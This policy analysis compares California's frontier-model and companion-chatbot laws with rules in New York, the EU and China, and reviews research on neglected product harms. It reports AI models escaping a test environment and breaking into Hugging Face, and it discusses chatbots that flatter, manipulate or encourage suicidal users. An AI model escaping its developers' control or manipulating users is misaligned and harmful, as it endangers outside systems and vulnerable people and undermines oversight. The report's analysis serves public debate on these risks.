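O'Reilly (2025) wrote in *AI regulation* that people then considered persuasiveness a risk of AI, but that if advertising became a significant source of revenue for AI companies, it was easy to imagine the narrative changing radically, with persuasiveness "dialed up to 11". He first published the essay in March 2025, before OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on April 15, and it reappeared on April 18.

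The first part of his warning partly came true. He expected advertising revenue to come before the change of attitude, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion almost ten months before it began testing ads in ChatGPT. Even in late 2026, ads brought in only about 4 percent of its revenue. The dates do not rule out a commercial motive, because a company can prepare for a business before it earns anything from it. But they are weak evidence for one, because OpenAI also had other reasons to simplify its framework, including the ones it gave.

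One critic quoted by Fortune wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues", but offered no evidence beyond the change itself. An internal memo that discussed the persuasion category together with advertising plans would be much better evidence. A commercial motive might have been unrelated to ads. Under the 2023 rules, a High rating for persuasion would have kept a model off the market, which gave OpenAI a reason to drop the category even if it sold only subscriptions.

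Comparing companies gives some evidence that advertising is not the main reason to stop treating persuasion as a risk. Google earns most of its revenue from ads, yet it added manipulation to its framework after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Anthropic refuses ads in Claude, but its policy did not cover persuasion in December 2025. However, three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Google's threshold barely restricts its advertising business because ordinary ads fall well short of severe harm through misuse.

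The second part of the warning, that companies would make their models more persuasive to earn more, is still a prediction. Outsiders could check whether ChatGPT is becoming more persuasive by giving successive versions the same shopping questions, without any instruction to persuade, and measuring how much each version changes what people intend to buy. A steady rise would not show whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to persuade or simply built a more capable model.

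## California's two laws of 2025 on companion chatbots and frontier models

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but in 2025 California made them compulsory for the largest AI developers and passed a separate law on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the frontier law, SB 53, on September 29 and the chatbot law, SB 243, on October 13, and both took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI probably falls under both, because it trains frontier models and sells a chatbot that many people confide in. But the laws have almost no duties in common, so a company could comply with one while causing the harm that the other is meant to prevent.

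### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California, whatever the company's size. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots, simple voice assistants and some video game characters are exempt. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it.

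The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small companion app that rents its model from another firm therefore has duties only under SB 243, while a laboratory that trains a model above the threshold but never lets the public talk to it has duties only under SB 53.

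| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Harm named | Suicide and self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a person, sexual content for known minors | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind |
| Main duties | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled, refer suicidal users to crisis services, remind known minors to take a break every three hours | Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers), publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers |
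| When duties apply | While people use the product | During development, internal use and release |
| Reports | From July 2027, yearly counts of crisis referrals and descriptions of protocols, to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services, exempt from public records requests |
| Penalty | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
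| Who may sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general, plus employees who suffer retaliation |

Both laws rely on documents that companies write themselves. A chatbot operator drafts its own suicide protocol, and a frontier developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its published framework. The developer can weaken the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

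A company whose product hurts someone is liable under either law only if it violated one of that law's requirements. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish or report required information, making a misleading statement, or not following its own framework. Under SB 243, an injured person has to show that a violation, such as a missing suicide protocol, caused the injury. Families who cannot show this may still sue under product liability law, since both statutes leave other legal duties in place.

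### Sixty deaths in one incident and in sixty conversations

Suppose a large developer's frontier model contributes to sixty deaths in each of two cases. In the first, an attacker uses the model's expert-level advice to make a nerve agent and releases it in a subway station. In the second, the developer sells the model as a companion, and sixty users in different cities die by suicide over a year, each after weeks of conversations in which the model encouraged them.

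SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

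The subway attack meets this definition if the risk was foreseeable and the attacker could not have found substantially the same advice elsewhere. The developer would have to report the deaths within 15 days of discovering the incident. Before the attack, the developer should have described in its framework how it tested for such abilities and what safeguards it applied.

The sixty suicides do not meet the definition because the threshold applies to the number of deaths in a single incident, not the total. The subway attack causes all 60 deaths in one incident, while each suicide is a separate incident with one death. If the chatbot contributed to 6,000 separate suicides, they still would not meet the definition.

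SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that releasing a faulty model is a single incident with sixty victims. But the conduct would still have to be on the law's list, which includes murder and evading human control. California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and a chatbot that flatters and agrees with users because its training rewarded this has not obviously evaded anyone's control. For the same reason, the suicides do not obviously fall under another clause, which requires developers to report any death caused by "loss of control" of a frontier model. Legislators would need to change the list as well as the threshold to bring the suicides under SB 53.

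Under SB 243, the companion's operator would need a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. If the operator had no protocol, the families could sue. If it had one and showed the crisis number every time, it might have complied even though sixty people died. Its annual report would include the number of referrals but not the number of deaths, and the referral count would not show whether the chatbot had encouraged anyone to kill themselves.

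SB 243 would do nothing to prevent the subway attack. The attacker already knows that he is talking to a machine, so a disclosure would give him no new information, and a crisis line number would not make a nerve agent harder to produce. Even if he said he wanted to die, the operator would have to refer him to help but would not have to withhold information about making the agent. The passengers in danger have never used the chatbot, so they would not see its notices.

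A single-incident threshold has a reasonable purpose, because a release of nerve gas leaves no time to learn from early cases, whereas regulators and courts can respond to a pattern of separate deaths. A threshold based on total deaths would also share a problem with OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, since some of the deaths would have happened without the chatbot. But these are reasons to test for harm spread across many incidents in a different way, such as by comparing death rates, and SB 243 has no such test.

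### Who backed and opposed the bills

SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the law contains key elements of the report.

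The experts' report described consumer protection as one benefit of transparency. It argued that well-designed policy could protect consumers while drawing on industry's expertise, and legislators repeated the point in SB 53's opening findings. The report cited the tobacco industry, which hid evidence about its products for decades, as a historical example. But cigarettes kill people one at a time, over years, so these deaths would never meet SB 53's single-incident threshold. The law requires disclosure, as the report recommended, but mostly for a much narrower set of harms.

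Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. TechNet and other trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened the bill and its backers gave up safety and liability provisions. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

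SB 243 faced less opposition in the legislature, passing the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). Its stated target was close to a commercialization risk. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), says the bill is meant to address "emotional manipulation" by companion chatbots, particularly in how they respond to suicidal users. In a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, one supporter said the chatbots appeared to be at least as addictive as social media.

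Legislators removed the provisions of SB 243 that would have tested for manipulation. The July 2025 version required regular independent audits and a count of how often a chatbot brought up suicide, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier version also required operators to take reasonable steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing. None of these requirements are in the final law. A company whose chatbot begs users to stay can comply as long as it discloses that the chatbot is AI and handles suicidal users and known minors as required.

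### Adam's Law

California went much further to protect children in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). According to another analysis by the committee, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the near-identical AB 2023 as too prescriptive, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought it too weak.

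Operators must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full, also regulates many features that companion apps use to keep people using them. By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications, though the memory rule is more flexible from age 16. Sessions end after an hour, and daily use is limited to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings.

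Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, flattering children excessively, or asking them to spend money to keep the relationship going. They may not use a child's conversations to build an advertising profile. These rules would cover the excessive warmth of OpenAI's April 2025 update and several of the replies De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye. California still has no comparable rules for adults.

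Adam's Law also requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a tool borrowed from frontier governance. The first independent audit is due by January 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not need one until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only for actual harm, and Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door* (2026) notes that the statute does not define the "serious emotional distress" they must show for emotional harm.

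Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but most of its new duties don't start until July 1. For those six months, the two statutes as written give children only the protections that all users have.

### Enforcement of SB 53

SB 53 did not cover the most prominent frontier incident since it took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. The law's reporting duty mostly depends on death, injury or a billion dollars in damage, and a break-in at a company's servers may cause none of these. A threshold written for catastrophes can therefore exclude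 both incidents that warn of a catastrophe and harm spread over many users.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* explains that OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. This would close the gap the attack exposed, but not the one in the companion case. SB 53's annual review would close neither gap, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

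The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI could be penalized under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

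On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's law on unfair business practices, claims that do not require fifty deaths. Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he proves that, the attack would have a commercial cause even though the danger came from a frontier model's capabilities. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and says it is strengthening its safeguards.

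How much SB 53 achieves will also depend on implementation choices that California is still making. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects these choices to matter well beyond the state. The law's first public summary of reported incidents is due in 2027.

### New York, the European Union and China

New York has a similar pair of laws. Its companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025, before California's, and requires operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind every user, not just children, that the companion is not human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the law does not give injured users a right to sue. Its frontier model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation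 and $3 million for later ones.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. The sixty suicides would fall below the original threshold and probably outside the amended act too.

A 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, combined the two subjects. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan. They would also have had to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill would not have covered a small companion app built on another company's model. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

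The European Union put both subjects in one law, the AI Act, but gave them separate rules. Since February 2025 the act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Neither ban sets a minimum model size or number of victims. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that helps them comply also covers manipulation.

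The EU's AI Act would cover the sixty suicides more easily. The companion's maker could be in breach of the act's ban on manipulation if its chatbot had used manipulative techniques that led users to harm themselves. Regulators would have to prove the technique, its effect on users' choices and the harm, which is harder than checking whether a company displayed a crisis number. For frontier models, the act's definition of systemic risk includes effects that come from a model's reach, and a single death can count as a serious incident. The act therefore treats products and frontier models separately without requiring all the deaths to occur at once.

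China's binding rules focus on the product. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. Services needed a security assessment once they reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, a threshold based on audience size rather than the computing power used in training. China's main document in 2025 on loss of control and help with weapons was a voluntary governance framework, whereas SB 53 is binding.

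### The FTC probe and federal preemption

The federal government has no equivalent of either California law, but the FTC is using general consumer law to investigate frontier incidents. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The demands cover records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

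The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what they did. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* reports that forty-two state attorneys general had already used similar reasoning in a letter warning that chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional" outputs may break consumer protection law. Consumer protection cases, like the states' suits against OpenAI, usually begin only after something has gone wrong.

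Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws through preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The next month, the FTC argued in a draft policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no power to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

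The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would treat state rules on frontier models and companion chatbots differently. As introduced in July 2026, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53. It would preserve state protections for minors and state rules for companies that deploy AI, so most of SB 243 and Adam's Law would probably survive. The effect on SB 53's existing duties is less clear, since they might not count as new.

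That treatment has some logic. A pathogen made with a model's help could spread from any state, and a developer cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each one. A companion app, however, can change its settings by location. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, wants Washington to handle catastrophic risks and states to keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He still opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because, he says, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who represented industry on the same panel, argued that conflicting state rules could drive smaller services out of some states.

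In November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making it a minimum standard that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). SB 53 would then still apply wherever it was stricter than the federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so her stricter version has better prospects in the Congress that meets in January 2027, where the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

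## Whether safety research and public debate neglect deployed products

California requires large frontier developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks, but it has no comparable rule for chatbots that keep adults talking. Strauss and colleagues argued in 2025 that published research has a similar gap. Among papers from eleven leading institutions, they found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers dealt with high-risk areas of deployed AI. This count supports a narrower claim than its headline suggests. Some critics go further and say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The best direct test of that claim found no such effect, but it measured only public opinion.

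### How the audit counted papers

The audit covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) from January 2020 to March 2025. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "GPT". They added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, and counted 9,439 papers on generative AI in total.

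To pick out the safety research, Strauss and colleagues kept papers that used at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust". They then used a language model to select the papers that concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178, and to sort these into eight categories. They name three different OpenAI models in describing this work, and they don't report checking the models' judgments against a human reader's.

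Adjusted for authorship, the totals are 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

Finally, they searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers, not only the safety papers, for keywords in eight risk areas. The table's last column gives the share of each area's papers that counted as safety research.

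| Risk area | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behavioral risks | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues counted 67 company papers and 217 university papers in these areas, which gives the figures of 4 and 6 percent. Behavioral risks include sycophancy, addiction, persuasion and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward signal. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

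The companies concentrated instead on testing and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Strauss and colleagues used two language models to review the testing papers and found that only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with products in use. The companies' choice of topics matters because other researchers cite their work heavily. Their papers had 119,845 citations, while more than twice as many university papers had 78,858.

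### What the percentages measure

The 4 and 6 percent are shares of all generative AI papers, including papers that have nothing to do with safety. Deployed products get a larger share of safety research, though still a minority. Multiplying the number of papers in each area by the fraction that is safety research, and adding the results, gives about 114 of 693 safety papers, or 16 percent. This estimate is rough, partly because one paper can fall into two areas.

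Many of the papers may not be about risk. The last column shows that only 18 percent of the finance papers are safety research, and the rest may well include papers on using language models to analyze markets.

The total of 9,439 is also uncertain, though none of the possible corrections would change the conclusion. The audit reaches that total by adding 8,261 papers listed under "All Generative AI" to 1,178 listed under "Safety & Reliability". If "all" includes the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues counted them twice, and the correct shares are about 5 percent for companies and 7 percent for universities. The audit's separate figures for each institution add up to the larger totals, which suggests that the label is wrong and the sum is right. But the description of how they filtered the papers implies a starting set of only about 7,000, which fits neither reading.

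The keyword search is a bigger problem because it matches only particular words in titles and abstracts. Its list for behavioral risks omits "manipulation" and "deception", the two main words in the title of the 2024 experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues on training models with user feedback. The list also omits "loneliness" and "dependence", which OpenAI and MIT studied in a trial of 981 ChatGPT users released in March 2025, the last month the audit covers.

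Even so, missed papers probably don't explain why the search found so little research on behavioral risks. Only 22 of the 5,105 papers covered these risks. If the search missed half of the relevant work, the true share would still be under 1 percent.

A count of publications also leaves out what companies study in private. OpenAI's researchers were working on emotional reliance before the flattering update of April 2025. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. The companies may therefore know more about their products than the audit suggests, but this does little to help regulators and parents who can read only published research.

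### Two explanations for the gap

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations, commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Companies have a commercial reason not to publish evidence that their chatbots are addictive, because it would help plaintiffs and competitors and might invite regulation.

Some of the figures fit the idea that companies favor research with commercial value. Companies published nearly as many papers on accuracy as universities did, despite publishing less than half as many papers overall. Customers notice wrong answers, so research on accuracy helps sell the product. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than their customers, while universities published 53.

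Behavioral risks account for about 0.4 percent of both company and university papers, which fits the commercial explanation less well. If companies avoided the topic to protect their products, universities should have studied it much more, since they have no chatbot to sell. Records of papers that a company's managers or lawyers had blocked would be better evidence for the commercial explanation. It would also help to know whether companies drop a topic once they start earning money from the behavior, while universities continue to study it.

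The second explanation could account for low numbers in both groups. Strauss and colleagues argue that research on alignment and testing grew out of a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely but enormous catastrophes and treats the model itself as the source of danger. They say it spread from companies to universities through centers such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Research on sycophancy fits this argument poorly. The audit's list of notable work on the subject includes several papers from Anthropic, a company closely associated with concern about existential risk. Alignment researchers had their own reason to study sycophancy, because a model that tells people what they want to hear is not doing what its developers intended. To show that concern about catastrophe displaced other work, Strauss and colleagues would need evidence such as grant records, or a comparison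 of what similar researchers studied before and after they took money from funders focused on existential risk.

A simpler explanation for the universities' neglect is that their researchers lack data on how people use deployed products. The audit describes this problem but does not weigh it against the other two explanations. A professor can pay for access to a model and test it for bias or dangerous knowledge, but cannot see how long people talk to ChatGPT or what happens to them afterward. If missing data is the main obstacle, giving researchers access to the data would help more than changing anyone's philosophy.

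### Research since the audit

The audit's data end a month before the GPT-4o update made sycophancy a public scandal. Since then, Cheng, Lee and colleagues have published experiments on flattering replies, De Freitas and colleagues have studied companion apps that try to keep users from leaving, and Hackenburg and colleagues have compared models with elite debaters. The review that Klem and Peters cite covered 113 studies of sycophancy alone. The audit covered only eleven institutions, so its count is not directly comparable, but the review makes it harder to argue that sycophancy is neglected.

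The same review supports the audit's more fundamental criticism. Researchers now study a product's typical fault much more often, but nearly all of those studies relied mainly on the API rather than the consumer apps.

Companies have also published studies of their own users, including OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in crisis. A month earlier, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written with OpenAI's data, reported that 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 percent concerned games and role-play. These shares suggest that companionship is a small part of ChatGPT use, though a small share of billions of messages can still involve many people.

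*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring harm. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, much as people preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

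That result is unwelcome to a company that sells a chatbot, so commercial incentives do not always keep such findings private. But the companies chose the questions and the samples, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Strauss and colleagues also note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered users of Anthropic's own app but not people who reached Claude through other businesses' products.

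### A proposal for outside access to usage data

Before the audit, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) had recommended that companies monitor the effects of their models after release and share data on how people use them. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the recommendations.

Strauss and colleagues propose a more detailed plan, modeled on how trades are reported in financial markets. For high-risk uses, companies would supply logs of events such as prompts and errors, traces of how the system handled each request, and records of which model version was running. A researcher could then link a change in behavior to a particular update.

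University researchers with verified credentials would get limited samples of the data, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Outsiders could then test whether an assistant tuned for engagement pushes people toward extreme content or addictive use. Strauss and colleagues say companies could provide this access at little cost, because they already use standard software to record what their systems do.

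Privacy is a harder problem than cost. The plan relies partly on differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The method works well for large counts. Noise that typically shifts a count by about ten users makes no practical difference to an estimate that 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania, but it could obscure a count of twelve people harmed by one feature in a small trial.

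It also works better for counts than for conversations. To judge whether a chatbot reinforced someone's delusion, a researcher has to read what it wrote, and people tell chatbots things about their illnesses, employers and marriages that could identify them even with their names deleted. As a compromise, researchers could submit questions and receive only totals, with an auditor checking the company's work. But they would have to know in advance what to look for, which is a serious limit when the harm is new.

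The other main objection is that companies that share logs may give evidence to people who want to sue them, because logs can show bias, leaks of private information or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for companies and researchers who take part. They compare it to American rules that require banks to report suspicious transactions and protect them from civil liability for reports filed in good faith.

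The comparison is weak in one respect, because a bank reports its suspicions about customers, whereas an AI company would be disclosing its own conduct. A safe harbor that covered every harm the data revealed could prevent families like the Raines from using the best evidence of what a company knew. A narrower version could protect companies for sharing data but leave them liable for the harm. Companies would then have little reason to share voluntarily, so legislators would probably have to require it. The EU already requires the largest platforms to give researchers some access to data, and it fined X partly for limiting that access.

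### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is about attention, not the number of papers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) attributes it to people who favor "responsible development" and see the focus on existential risk as a diversion from more imminent dangers such as misinformation and lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim with three preregistered survey experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. Some people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. If the catastrophic headlines distracted people, those who read them should have worried less about problems such as bias and misinformation.

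The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks.

An earlier exercise offers less direct evidence of the same thing. In June 2023, weeks after prominent researchers and executives publicly warned of extinction from AI, the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,000 Americans rank statements about how to make AI safe for the public. The top-ranked of the 136 statements was about overreliance on systems that people do not understand. One participant who used ChatGPT daily said she saw herself becoming dependent on it. But the project wrote 92 of the statements itself, and it had no comparison group of people who had not heard the warnings.

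These results concern worry, and someone who reads about a rogue AI system can become more anxious about it without becoming less anxious about a child's chatbot. Money and time, however, are limited. A foundation that spends $10 million a year and moves $3 million into research on biological weapons has $3 million less for everything else, unless the new topic attracts new donors. Hoes and Gilardi did not study foundations, legislators or company managers, so distraction could still affect what these groups fund, pass into law or build.

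Evidence about such decisions is scarce and mixed. California's legislature passed SB 53 and SB 243 in the same session, so a bill about catastrophe did not prevent a bill about companion chatbots. Legislators removed the audits from SB 243, but nothing in the public record ties that decision to their work on SB 53. OpenAI's launch process in April 2025 fits the distraction claim better, since it provided for tests for weapons risks but none for sycophancy. Still, this would be distraction only if OpenAI had considered a sycophancy test and given the staff or time to weapons testing instead. The company may simply not have seen the need for one.

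According to Koçak and colleagues, the two debates also involve different kinds of disagreement. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. Disputes over existential risk were mostly about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions played a much larger role in disputes over AI and human relationships.

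In one example, Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, cites measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that people want, though he does not contest those reductions. More usage data could show how often the comfort lasts, but it would not settle that disagreement. The analysis suggests that a person could change their mind completely about superintelligence and still have the same view of Replika. However, the guests on one podcast do not represent the public debate, and the analysis does not test whether one topic crowds out another.

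### How experts compare the two kinds of risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks that AI poses over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

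For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, a split of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points meant an average severity of 3.15 and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The harm could come from multiple incidents, whereas the threshold in SB 53 requires it to come from a single one.

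| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These five had the highest average severity, assuming that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Two of them are the usual concerns of frontier safety frameworks. But "competitive dynamics" means a race for economic or strategic advantage that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which is largely a commercial cause. The experts estimated that practical, affordable measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7 percent, while the chance from dangerous capabilities would still be 12 percent.

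The risk closest to companion chatbots is "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence. It came 20th out of 24 for severity, but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice some risks outside their own field more readily, or that the severity scale misses part of what worries them. The second suggestion is plausible because the scale's ten kinds of harm do not include loneliness, dependence or mental illness.

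The scale also works poorly for slow financial losses. A study assistant that cost students $5 billion a year would cost them $25 billion over five years, which falls in the gap between "severe" (up to $10 billion) and "catastrophic" (from $100 billion).

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, but these probabilities may be too high. People who study a danger may overestimate it, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The top five risks also differ too little in average severity for their order to mean much. A severity ranking alone cannot show that researchers neglect a risk, since that also depends on how much work already exists and how much more would help.

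### A safety index that grades both

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how one organization concerned with large-scale risks treats ordinary products. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. One area covers current harms, and another covers existential safety, meaning a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

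| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
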